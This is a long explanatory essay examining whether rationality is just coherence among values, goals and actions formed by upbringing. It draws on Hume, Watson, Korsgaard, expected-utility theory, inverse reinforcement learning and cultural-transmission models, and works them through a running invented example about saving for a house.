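# Values formed by upbringing and rationality as goal-directed action

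## The argument and its terms

Practical rationality concerns what people do, unlike theoretical rationality, which concerns what they believe. On one old and popular view, practical reason serves a person's ends but does not choose them, so a person is rational if her actions achieve her ends. It is also an everyday observation that people's ends depend a good deal on how their families and schools brought them up. Together, these ideas seem to imply that rationality is a fit between a person's own values, goals and actions, and that what is rational for one person may not be rational for another who grew up differently.

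Philosophers of practical reason, developmental psychologists and economists have each written at length about some part of this claim. No standard text states all of it as one argument, so the four steps here are a reconstruction:

1. To act rationally is to act so as to reach one's goals, given one's beliefs.
2. The goals that matter here are the ones that express one's values.
3. Upbringing forms a person's values.
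4. So a person is rational when her values, goals and actions cohere, and what is rational differs with upbringing.

Ideas similar to the first two steps also circulate outside philosophy. Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?*, an introduction for general readers, defines instrumental rationality as the capacity and propensity to choose actions that effectively pursue one's goals and values. This definition groups goals with values, but Step 2 distinguishes them because a person can pursue a goal that serves nothing she values.

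In an invented case, Ruth's parents never borrowed money and raised her to think debt shameful. She now wants to own a house, and every month she puts cash aside for it. Her value, goal and action fit together, so by step 4 she is rational (assuming for now that cash savings can grow faster than house prices). Tom earns the same salary in the same town, but his parents talked about their mortgage as an ordinary bill. If he wants a house, borrowing may well be the rational choice for him.

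### Values and goals

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He lists five features that he finds in the work of many earlier researchers. Values are beliefs linked to emotion, and they motivate people. They are more general than norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Each person also ranks them by importance, so two people can hold the same values but rank them differently.

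"Debt is shameful" is an attitude by the test of generality, so it must rest on some broader value. Several of Schwartz's ten basic values could fill that role. Ruth may care about security and see a loan as a threat to it. She may care about tradition, or about conformity to what her parents expect. Or she may care about self-direction and dislike the hold a creditor would have over her. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives side by side and conflicting ones far apart, and self-direction lies across from security, conformity and tradition. So the same attitude to debt could rest on values that would lead Ruth to opposite choices about, say, leaving a safe job. Nobody can check whether her actions fit her values without knowing what those values are. Suppose the value behind her attitude is independence, in the sense of owing nobody anything.

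Schwartz calls values abstract goals, but it is clearer to keep the two terms separate. A value is a lasting, general standard by which a person ranks options as better or worse, and a goal is a particular outcome that she sets out to bring about. Ruth can reach the goal of owning a house and be done with it, but she cannot finish being independent. The psychologist Daphna Oyserman (2015) draws a similar distinction in *Values, Psychology of*, where she writes that values provide a general rationale for more specific goals and also favour particular methods of reaching them. Many people who hate debt are content to rent, so Ruth's value may not have given her the goal of owning a house, but it certainly rules out one way of reaching it. "Express" in step 2 therefore has to cover both giving a rationale for a goal and favouring or ruling out ways of reaching it.

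Schwartz describes a laboratory game that bears on how tightly values govern action. In it, 90 participants in Israel rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives, and each then divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those who cooperated kept the equivalent of 1 euro and gave their partner 0.80, giving up another 0.20 they could have kept. Among participants who rated benevolence (care for the people close to one) high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. Schwartz points out that this correlation does not show that the values caused the choices, but he cites separate experiments in which bringing a value to mind changed behaviour.

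Oyserman puts more weight on that condition, holding that even a sincerely endorsed value will not influence what a person does unless something makes it salient at the time. Ruth could sign up for a store card because nothing in the shop reminded her of what she thinks about debt. A person can therefore act against her values without changing her mind about them, and so fail to achieve the coherence in step 4.

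### Valuing and merely wanting

People also want things that they do not value at all. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished wanting from valuing in *Free Agency* (1975), while working on a puzzle about freedom. An addict who takes a drug does so intentionally, and in that sense does what he wants, yet many of us hesitate to call him free. Watson answered that "what a person most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or what he most values.

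Desire and value can diverge completely. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, desire and value diverge only in degree. A person values two things, but the strength of her desires does not match how she ranks them. Ruth sees some good in an expensive dinner and much more in the house, but on a Friday evening she may still want the dinner more.

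People can want the same thing in different ways. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant, or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished. These wants differ in where they come from and what part they play among her other ends. Watson accordingly identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". Together with her factual beliefs, these values yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls these values her valuational system, and he calls whatever actually moves her to act her motivational system. The two must overlap a good deal, since a professed value that never inclined anyone to do anything would not be a value, but they need not coincide. Watson was explaining freedom and not rationality,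 but a mismatch between the two systems is just the sort of incoherence that step 4 concerns.

Watson denied that values are desires about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt had proposed in 1971 that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire for it to be the one that moves her. Watson objected that a higher-order desire is still a desire, so it only adds one more desire to the conflict, and a person might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as to her first-order ones. He added that in most practical thinking, people first ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires should move them.

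Watson's distinction is a problem for step 3, because upbringing can give people wants that are not values. He describes someone who has learned by habit to avoid divorce in all cases, and who is still averse to it even though he sees no justification for staying married. Such an aversion looks like a value from outside, because people express it in moral language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they go against it. But Watson classes it with hunger and anger as a nonrational desire, because it does not depend on the person's present judgement.

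Asked calmly, Ruth might defend owing nobody anything as part of a good life. Or she might say that a mortgage is sensible and that she winces at the word because of her father. In the second case her cash savings express only a trained reaction, and they would not count in her favour under step 2. So step 3 is true only if upbringing goes beyond training reactions and leads to internalization, the process by which a child comes to hold a standard as their own and no longer obeys it only under pressure.

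Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with articulate life plans, and his definition will be hard to apply to anyone who has never asked what she stands for. Ruth's parents may well have shaped her calm judgements too, so judging calmly does not free her from their influence. Watson's test is whether she endorses the standard now, whatever its source. She cannot set aside all her values at once to inspect them, because on Watson's account a person disowns some of her ends and principles only from the standpoint of others that she keeps.

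### Desire, intention and action

Desire is the least precise of these terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that desire is a disposition to act. In the theory's more careful version, someone who desires something is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. In this sense, Ruth can desire a month by the sea for years and never book it, because she desires other things more.

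A rival theory equates desiring a thing with believing it good. If that were right, every desire would be a valuation, and Watson's distinction between the two would disappear. Watson's example of the mother at the bath is strong evidence against the theory. Animals are too, since rats seem to want to get away from cats and presumably have no idea of the good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have defended a softer version, on which the desired thing only appears good and the person may believe it isn't. Their version allows desire and value to differ, and it is compatible with the four steps.

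Intention adds a commitment to reaching a goal. Ruth wants both the seaside and the house, but she intends to get only the house, which is her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions control conduct, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering them and use them in further reasoning about means. Intentions are also usually partial plans, so Ruth can intend to buy a house long before she has settled on a street.

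An action, here, is something a person does with an aim she is aware of. An entry on human agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as activity directed at a goal, commonly one the agent has adopted after an overall assessment of her options. In Donald Davidson's early theory, the activity is connected to the aim because the agent favours actions of a certain kind and believes that this is one of them. Ruth's monthly transfer counts as saving for a house because she favours actions that help her buy one and believes that the transfer does. If she spends nothing in March because she is in bed with flu, her balance grows as she intended, but only by luck, so that month's saving is little evidence of how rational she is.

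### Three meanings of "rational"

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, given one's beliefs. Coherence means that a person's values, beliefs, goals and actions fit together, whatever their content. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for or against having a goal.

Philosophers often call coherence "structural rationality", usually applying the term more narrowly, to mental states such as beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that an observer can detect incoherence while knowing almost nothing about the person's circumstances. For example, someone is incoherent if she intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam to get in, but does not intend to take it. This is true whether or not medicine would suit her.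 An observer would need to know what information she has about her chances, the costs and the career to judge whether she is substantively rational in wanting to be a doctor.

### Two gaps

Steps 1 to 3 support half of the conclusion. If acting rationally means serving goals that express one's values, and upbringing forms those values, then rational action will vary with upbringing, as it does between Ruth and Tom. This result is modest enough that even a firm believer in substantive rationality can accept it, since what a person cares about plausibly affects what she has reason to do.

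The claim that rationality requires only coherence goes much further, and the steps do not establish it. Suppose Ruth's horror of debt is so strong that she leaves a treatable illness untreated rather than borrow money for the operation. Her values, goals and actions may be perfectly coherent, but many people would still call her choice irrational because there are strong reasons against it. Gambling one's life savings on a horse race seems irrational for the same reason, whether or not the gambler's attitudes conflict. One could insist that step 1 is a complete account of rationality and so rules out this verdict, but step 1 would then assume the claim in dispute.

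The gap between being coherent and having good reasons is easy to miss because incoherence is a fault. The entry on structural rationality adapts an example from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. If her mistake were ignoring a reason that her goal gives her, people could create reasons for atrocities just by deciding to commit them. Darwall instead holds that Jo breaks a requirement of coherence, which implies nothing about what she has reason to do. She could meet it equally well by dropping the plan to kill Jay. In *Which Reasons?* (2021), Fogal and Worsnip likewise argue that being coherent is not the same as responding to reasons of any kind. If they are right, showing that Ruth is coherent does not settle whether she has good reason to refuse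 the loan.

Some philosophers accept the stronger claim. John Broome and, in his 1998 work, T. M. Scanlon identify rationality with coherence. One argument for this view is that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, while reasons can change when her mind does not. In Broome's example, Lois's fish contains salmonella, which is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know this and is not irrational to take a bite. Opponents answer that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available. The dispute may be partly verbal, because philosophers on Broome's side still ask what a person has most reason to do, but don't call this a question of rationality. Ruth's untreated illness would still be a problem, though they would not call it a problem of rationality. Either way, the view that rationality is coherence needs its own defence,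 which steps 1 to 3 do not provide.

Step 3 leaves a different gap, because it states a cause. Ruth's upbringing explains why she thinks debt is shameful, but that alone does not make debt shameful or give her a good reason to avoid it. Justifying her view requires a further premise, perhaps that people ought to live by the standards of their childhood, or that no standard is better founded than any other. Both are large ethical claims, and no study of child development could establish either. Critics who tell Ruth "You only think that because of your parents" also rely on a further premise, that parents are a poor guide to such matters, which itself needs an argument.

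The argument also depends less on the step about upbringing than it seems to. If Ruth had taken her view of debt from a novel she read at forty, steps 1 and 2 would still lead to the same advice. Schwartz lists parenting as only one influence on people's values, along with temperament, friends, culture and the political and economic system. He also reports that adults keep adapting their values to their circumstances. For instance, people whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction. If step 3 is only partly true, most of the argument still holds, but its conclusion has to be that what is rational varies with whatever formed a person's values, including but not limited to upbringing.

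## Rationality as serving one's goals

Step 1 is a version of the instrumental view, on which instrumental rationality is all there is to acting rationally. Its defenders can stay neutral about whether any goal is objectively worth having, because they take a person's goals as a psychological fact and assess only how she pursues them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, many philosophers find the instrumental norm, which requires taking the means to one's ends, the least controversial one in the field, and it has widely been treated in the modern era as the only unproblematic one. People who believe in objective values usually agree that following this norm is part of being rational, but deny that it is the whole.

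### Hume on reason and the passions

The classic source is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. By "passions" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions.

Hume argues that reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects, and that neither kind moves people who don't already want something. A merchant adds up his account with another trader only because he wants to pay what he owes and go to market. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to somebody who is indifferent to both. Only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so reason, which produces none, cannot hold back a passion either. He concludes that "Reason is, and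 ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions cannot contradict reason because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world and so cannot be false. A man's anger, he writes, no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. People can therefore call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person acting on it chooses means that won't work because he is wrong about causes. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault is in the judgement. Apart from such mistakes, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

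Most people would say they have felt reason struggle with desire, as Ruth does on a Friday evening when she wants the expensive dinner and thinks of the house. Hume explains this by saying that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. He thought strength of mind consists in calm passions prevailing over violent ones. He would presumably have said that Watson's cool judgements about the good life are calm passions too, and so would have seen less difference between valuing and wanting than Watson did.

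The modern instrumental view counts more conduct as irrational than Hume's does. John Broome imagines someone in a burning hotel who wants to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume's view gives no grounds for criticising him, yet his conduct is plainly irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses this case against Hume, and reports that many philosophers now read him as a sceptic about all practical reason. Calling the man irrational requires the rule that Jo broke in Darwall's example, that people must either intend the means they believe necessary or give up the end.

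### Expected utility

That rule deals with one end at a time and with means that a person thinks necessary. People usually have many ends, and they have to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Decision theorists and economists handle this with a formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o|a) is how probable the person thinks the outcome is if she takes the action. U(o), the utility of the outcome, is a number for how strongly she prefers it to the alternatives. Σ is an instruction to multiply the two for each outcome and add up the results. The total, EU(a), is the expected utility of the action, and the rational choice is the action with the highest total. (The numbers exist only if her preferences are consistent with one another, which is a substantial condition.)

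Suppose Ruth assigns a utility of 100 to owning the house without debt, 60 to owning it with a mortgage, 30 to renting without debt, and 0 to losing the house while still owing money. She thinks she has a 90% chance of keeping up the payments if she borrows, so borrowing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54. If she saves in cash, she can buy the house only if prices stay flat long enough for her to catch up. If she thinks the chance of that is 70%, saving has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79, so she should save. If she thinks it is 5%, saving has an expected utility of only 33.5, so she should borrow.

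Her values enter through the utilities. If Ruth hated debt so much that she gave the mortgaged house a utility of 20, borrowing would score 18, and she should keep avoiding loans even though she would probably rent for life. Tom hardly minds a mortgage. If he rates the mortgaged house at 95 and otherwise agrees with Ruth, including her optimism about prices, borrowing scores 85.5 for him and saving scores 79. This supports the modest half of step 4, that Ruth and Tom can have different rational choices even with the same information and salary.

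The instrumental view can also criticise particular desires without appealing to objective values. Someone's wish for more leisure may be unwise by her own standards if acting on it would ruin a career she cares about more. Hume allowed no such criticism, since he thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be a lesser good over a greater one.

Some philosophers doubt that rational people must maximise anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason mentions people who settle for an outcome that is good enough, people who treat their plans as more or less fixed instead of constantly recalculating, and people who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than the formula allows. Defenders of maximising reply that assigning suitable utilities can accommodate such cases. They may be right, although this flexibility creates other problems.

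Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defines instrumental rationality more simply, as "systematically achieving your values", in Read the Sequences' *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*. The word "systematically" excludes luck. A lottery win would get Ruth her house, but it would not make her any more rational for having bought the ticket. His standard is more demanding than the formula because it requires a person to achieve her values. She can maximise expected utility by her own probabilities and still fail repeatedly if those probabilities are badly wrong. Yudkowsky treats that fault as a failure of epistemic rationality, which he defines as systematically making one's beliefs more accurate.

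### Petrol in the gin bottle

Bernard Williams gave the standard example of the problem of how much a false belief should count against someone's rationality in a 1979 paper on reasons for action. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

Williams thought the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although the man thinks he does. Williams tied a person's reasons to their "subjective motivational set", which includes desires and also loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation. Nothing in the man's set gives him a reason to drink petrol. But mixing the drink does fit with what he wants and believes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality observes of a similar drinker. He therefore counts as rational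 under Step 1, which includes the phrase "given one's beliefs". If he ignored a strong smell of petrol, his fault would be in how he formed his belief.

### Ruth's arithmetic

In the first version of Ruth's story, her savings could outpace house prices. Suppose instead that the house costs 200,000 today and rises 4% a year, while she saves 10,000 a year in cash, earning no interest.

| End of year | Price of the house | Ruth's savings | Gap |
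|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 224,973 | 30,000 | 194,973 |
| 6 | 253,064 | 60,000 | 193,064 |
| 7 | 263,186 | 70,000 | 193,186 |
| 10 | 296,049 | 100,000 | 196,049 |
| 20 | 438,225 | 200,000 | 238,225 |
| 30 | 648,680 | 300,000 | 348,680 |

For six years she gets closer to the price, though only by about 7,000 in all. In the sixth year the price passes 250,000, and from then on its 4% annual rise is more than the 10,000 she saves each year, so the gap keeps widening. To buy the house by saving a fixed sum, she would have to save at least about 21,300 a year, and at that rate it would take 25 years. If she started at 10,000 and raised the sum by 4% every year, she would need 42 years.

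Whether Ruth is irrational depends on what she believes. If she thinks prices will stay flat, she expects to buy the house after 20 years. Like the man with the petrol, she has a plan that fits her beliefs, but one of them is false. She may well be at fault for that false belief, since house prices are easy to look up. If she knows the figures but still intends to buy the house and won't consider anything but her cash savings, she is like the man on the windowsill, except that she has more time to change her mind.

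She could also look at the table and decide that she would rather rent than owe anybody money. She would give up her goal and keep her value, and nothing in the instrumental view counts against that. At her salary and these prices, refusing to borrow rules out owning this house. So Ruth can't check the coherence in step 4 by introspection alone. A value and a goal that seem compatible may turn out to conflict once she looks up house prices.

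### Action for its own sake

Ruth saves in order to buy the house, but her refusal to borrow may not be a means to anything. In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action from value-rational action. In instrumentally rational action, people use their expectations about the world to attain ends that they have calculated. People act value-rationally when they consciously believe that a form of behaviour is valuable for its own sake, perhaps on ethical, aesthetic or religious grounds, and engage in it regardless of its prospects of success. Weber added that the more absolute the value, the more irrational such action looks from the instrumental standpoint, because the person takes less account of the consequences.

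If Weber is right that this is a kind of rational action, step 1 seems too narrow. One reply is that a means need not cause its end. Playing one bar of a sonata is part of the performance rather than a cause of it, and philosophers often count such parts as means. Similarly, turning down this loan is part of living without debt.

That reply covers many cases, but not all. Suppose Ruth needs a small loan to repair the car she drives to work. She expects that without it she will lose her job and have to borrow far more next year. If her goal is to have as little debt as possible over her life, she should take the loan. If she thinks that she simply ought not to borrow, she will refuse it, even though refusing will lead her to borrow more. She is then honouring a value rather than promoting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this sort of action as a counterexample to the claim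 that every reason for acting is a reason to bring something about.

Defenders of the formula can still accommodate Ruth by including the act itself in the outcome and assigning a very low utility to any future in which she borrows today. Refusing is then the rational choice under the formula. This suggests that step 1 can hold despite Weber's distinction, as long as "goal" covers doing a certain kind of thing as well as getting something done.

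But if any action can count as its own goal, then every action achieves a goal and nobody ever fails. Ruth's 30 years of deposits could be described as success at putting money in a savings account. To avoid this, a defender of this view needs a criterion for distinguishing acts a person values for their own sake from acts she performs as a means. Weber's definition includes one, since he required a conscious belief in the value of the act. By that test, Ruth's refusal to borrow might count as valued for its own sake, but her deposits almost certainly would not.

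### What gives the rule its authority

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) asks why people should follow the rule of taking the means to their ends. She observes that most philosophers find the rule uncontroversial and have not explained its basis. She argues that reason cannot require people to take the means to any end unless it also requires them to have certain ends.

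She argues in part that followers of Hume cannot explain how the rule could guide anybody. Suppose that Ruth spends this month's savings on the Friday dinner. If her end is simply whatever she most wants at the moment, then on Friday her end was dinner, and she took a very effective means to it. She would have obeyed the rule whatever she did, and a rule that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. We can say that she failed only if she still had reason on Friday to save for the house, even though it was no longer what she wanted most.

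Korsgaard thinks this claim comes from the will. Willing an end, unlike desiring it, means committing oneself to bringing it about, which she compares to giving oneself a law. To make that commitment, Ruth must see the house as good in some way and think she has a reason to pursue it. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression stop them from pursuing their ends never really wills anything, and so does not exist as an agent.

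Critics have answered both points, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person can pursue an end she sees nothing good in, as people do when they act against their better judgement, and still pursue it well or badly. Kant himself compared a doctor trying to cure a patient with a poisoner trying to kill one, and either would be incoherent if he refused to intend the means he believed necessary. The threat to agency arises only for someone who fails nearly all the time. One Friday dinner leaves Ruth's agency intact, so this argument gives her no reason to have stayed at home.

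In a related argument from 1998, Jean Hampton claimed that people are open to criticism for ignoring the means to their ends whether or not they want to follow the rule, so the rule is an objective norm. Anyone who rejects objective values because they have no place in a scientific picture of the world must then explain why this norm is an exception. *Against All Reason?*, a defence of desire-based views, replies by questioning whether the norm exists. It sets two conditions for a satisfactory norm, "reasonable expectation" and "possible violation", and argues that some readings of the instrumental rule meet one and some meet the other, but none meets both. If so, Hampton's argument loses its premise. But a defender of step 1 who accepted this reply would give up something important, because step 1 was meant to be a standard that people can fail to meet.

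In 2001 James Dreier offered a more modest defence of the rule that one should take the means to one's ends, using a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the Tortoise still won't draw it, and adding more such premises doesn't help. Someone who refuses to take the means to any of her ends presents a similar problem. Giving her the end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, since she would not take the means to that one either. Dreier infers that nobody can have practical reasons unless she is prepared to reason from ends to means. If he is right, the rule does not get its authority from the worth of any particular end.

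Dreier went on to conclude that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. That doesn't follow. Being able to reason from ends to means may be necessary for having reasons, but it doesn't determine which reasons people have, and some could be reasons for or against the ends themselves.

Korsgaard has not shown that reason prescribes any ends, because the rule could require only coherence, which Ruth can achieve by giving up the end. The Friday example is harder to dismiss. The instrumental view can find fault with Ruth only if her ends are something more than whichever desire she happens to act on. Step 2 offers a way to make this distinction, because it counts only the goals that express her values. It also means that we must know what Ruth values before we can apply step 1 to her.

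### Reading values off behaviour

As a shortcut, economists infer people's preferences from their choices. These "revealed preferences" are convenient for predicting what people will buy. But if choices are the only evidence, almost anything a person does will count as maximising her utility, including sitting on a windowsill in a burning hotel. To find mistakes, an observer has to simultaneously work out what the person wants and how good she is at getting it.

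*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine both what she wants and how rationally she pursues it. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies equally to human observers. It describes a person in three parts. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much she wants it. Her planner, p, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly her policy, or p(R) = π.

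The observer in their proof already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help. Yet any reward function whatever is compatible with it, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into that policy. Three pairs are especially easy to construct. Here they are for one of Ruth's choices, between saving in cash and borrowing:

| Planner | Reward for saving | Reward for borrowing | What Ruth does |
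|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Saves |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Saves |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and always saves | 0 | 0 | Saves |

In the top row, Ruth likes saving and does what she likes. In the middle row, all the rewards have the opposite sign, so she would rather borrow, but her planner is also reversed and always picks what she wants least. In the bottom row, she wants nothing, and saving is a kind of reflex. The same construction works for every situation in her life, so the three Ruths always act the same way.

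Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether Ruth wants the house or dreads it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields Ruth's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table are only slightly more complex than the policy, since a few short instructions will build them from it. And for any sensible account of Ruth, there is a reversed account that adds little more than two minus signs.

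They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include every such quirk and its strength. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture with informal support, and all their claims about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The basic result, that every reward function fits, doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

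A natural objection is that people are not black boxes. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a plainer presentation of the same argument, replied that if an agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the action whose result scores highest, as a chess program does, then one can look inside and see what it is scoring. This is a good point and may eventually help with brains, but somebody still has to interpret what is there. The essay's author asked about a chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. Does it want to keep them, or does it want to win and overrate bishops because of a programming error?

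The essay also describes a simple device that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. Flipping the switch might be like coercive brain surgery that overrides what the device wants, like freeing it from tiresome social obligations, or like changing what gives it pleasure. All three interpretations fit everything the device does. One could interpret Ruth's childhood and her refusal to borrow in the same three ways, so her behaviour alone won't show whether her parents gave her a value or trained her to act against one.

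People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient. But the assumptions are not the same everywhere. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

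If we ask Ruth what she wants, her answers are behaviour too, and her policy already includes them. An anti-rational Ruth would tell us with apparent sincerity that she longed for a house. To take her at her word, we have to assume that she mostly knows her own mind and mostly says what she thinks. Watson's test requires a similar assumption, since anyone using it has to trust her calm answers. These assumptions are reasonable, and daily life would be impossible without them, but we could not have established them by watching Ruth, however long we watched.

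The instrumental view therefore needs an account of a person's values that does not come from her behaviour alone. Ruth's 30 years of deposits are a failure if we assume she wants the house, but if we know only about the deposits, she could just as well like having money in the bank and have succeeded.

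## How upbringing forms values

An observer cannot tell what Ruth values from her savings account, and has to take even what she says about her values partly on trust. Step 3 seems to offer a way around this, because if upbringing forms values, then facts about Ruth's childhood are evidence of what she cares about. The strength of that evidence depends on how, and how often, a parent's standard becomes a child's. Suppose Ruth has a sister, Anna, who grew up in the same house and took out a car loan at nineteen without hesitating. Any account of how upbringing forms values has to be consistent with both sisters' choices.

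### Perceiving and accepting a standard

Psychologists have often asked which kind of discipline works best, for example whether parents should reason with a child or use their power over the child. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, shifted attention to what the child does with the parent's message. In their account, a child internalizes a value by first perceiving the message accurately and then accepting it.

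Either step can fail on its own. Anna may have thought that her parents never borrowed because no bank would lend to them, in which case she missed their message. Or she may have understood it and decided they were wrong. Ruth may have misunderstood her parents too. Perhaps they objected only to buying luxuries on credit, and she thought they objected to all debt. Their teaching would then have caused her to form a value they didn't hold.

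Research on politics supports treating recognising parents' values and wanting to adopt them as separate steps, because different things affect each one. According to *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021), children in more politicized families were better at recognising their parents' political values, but no keener to adopt them. Closeness to their parents, and the strength of the parents' own values, made children want to be like their parents but did not help them recognise what their parents believed. Education did not help children recognise their parents' affiliation either, and it seemed to make them more likely to reject the affiliation they thought their parents had. So a child who is close to her parents can easily misread their values and sincerely adopt a standard they never held.

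Whether children accept a parent's lessons also depends on what they think of the parent. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes children in insecure relationships who see a parent as hostile, unfair and untrustworthy. They read even mild control as mean-spirited and come to resent and reject the parent's lessons. Children in secure relationships see the parent as trustworthy and responsive. If this is right, two sisters could hear the same rule, enforced in the same way, and only one would adopt it as her own.

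All this assumes that the child is old enough to interpret what adults say. *Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary on Grusec and Goodnow's paper, describes their model as best suited to middle childhood and adolescence and suggests other processes for younger children. One is social referencing, in which a child who is unsure about something checks how an adult reacts to it. If Ruth, at four, saw her father stiffen whenever a bill arrived, she could have learned that owing money was frightening long before she knew what a loan was. That sounds more like the beginning of a trained reaction than of a value in Watson's sense, though she might later build a value on it.

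Acceptance also comes in degrees. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish four in their self-determination theory. Under external regulation, a child follows a rule to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Under introjection, she pressures herself to follow it so that she won't feel guilty or ashamed. With identification, she understands the reason for the rule and thinks it important. With integration, she has also made it fit with her other values. If Ruth thinks a mortgage is sensible but winces at the word, she has reached only introjection. If she calmly defends owing nobody anything, she has reached at least identification, which step 3 requires. She would refuse the loan in either case, so her parents might not know how fully she had accepted the rule.

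### Parents and everyone else

Children also learn from people other than their parents. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, set out a simple model of this in which everybody has one of two traits and each parent has one child. Say that the traits are being averse to debt and being relaxed about it. A parent's direct teaching succeeds with probability *d*. If it fails, the child copies somebody from the parent's generation at random, and that person has the parent's trait with probability *q*, the trait's share of the population. The chance that the child ends up with the parent's trait is

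P = d + (1 − d)q

If *d* is 0.4 and a quarter of adults are debt-averse, a debt-averse parent has a debt-averse child with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. If relaxed parents teach equally well, their children become debt-averse with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

The share of debt-averse people changes at the rate q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂), where d₁ is the success rate of debt-averse parents and d₂ that of relaxed ones. If those rates were fixed and one was higher, the trait with the better teachers would spread until everybody had it. Real societies keep their differences, and Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents choose how hard to try. Parents in their model judge a child's behaviour by their own preferences, so they would rather the child did not acquire the other trait. The strength of this preference, written ΔV, is what the model calls cultural intolerance. Teaching is also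 costly, and on a standard assumption about the cost, the best choice for a parent is

d = (1 − share of own trait) × ΔV

Parents whose trait is common can leave much of the work of passing it on to the neighbours, while parents in a minority have to do it themselves. The table shows the results for invented ΔV values of 0.6 for debt-averse parents and 0.3 for relaxed parents.

| Debt-averse share of adults | d, debt-averse parents | d, relaxed parents | Chance that a debt-averse parent has a debt-averse child | Share one generation later |
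|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.075 | 59% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 65% | 54% |
| 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 73% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 91% | 88% |

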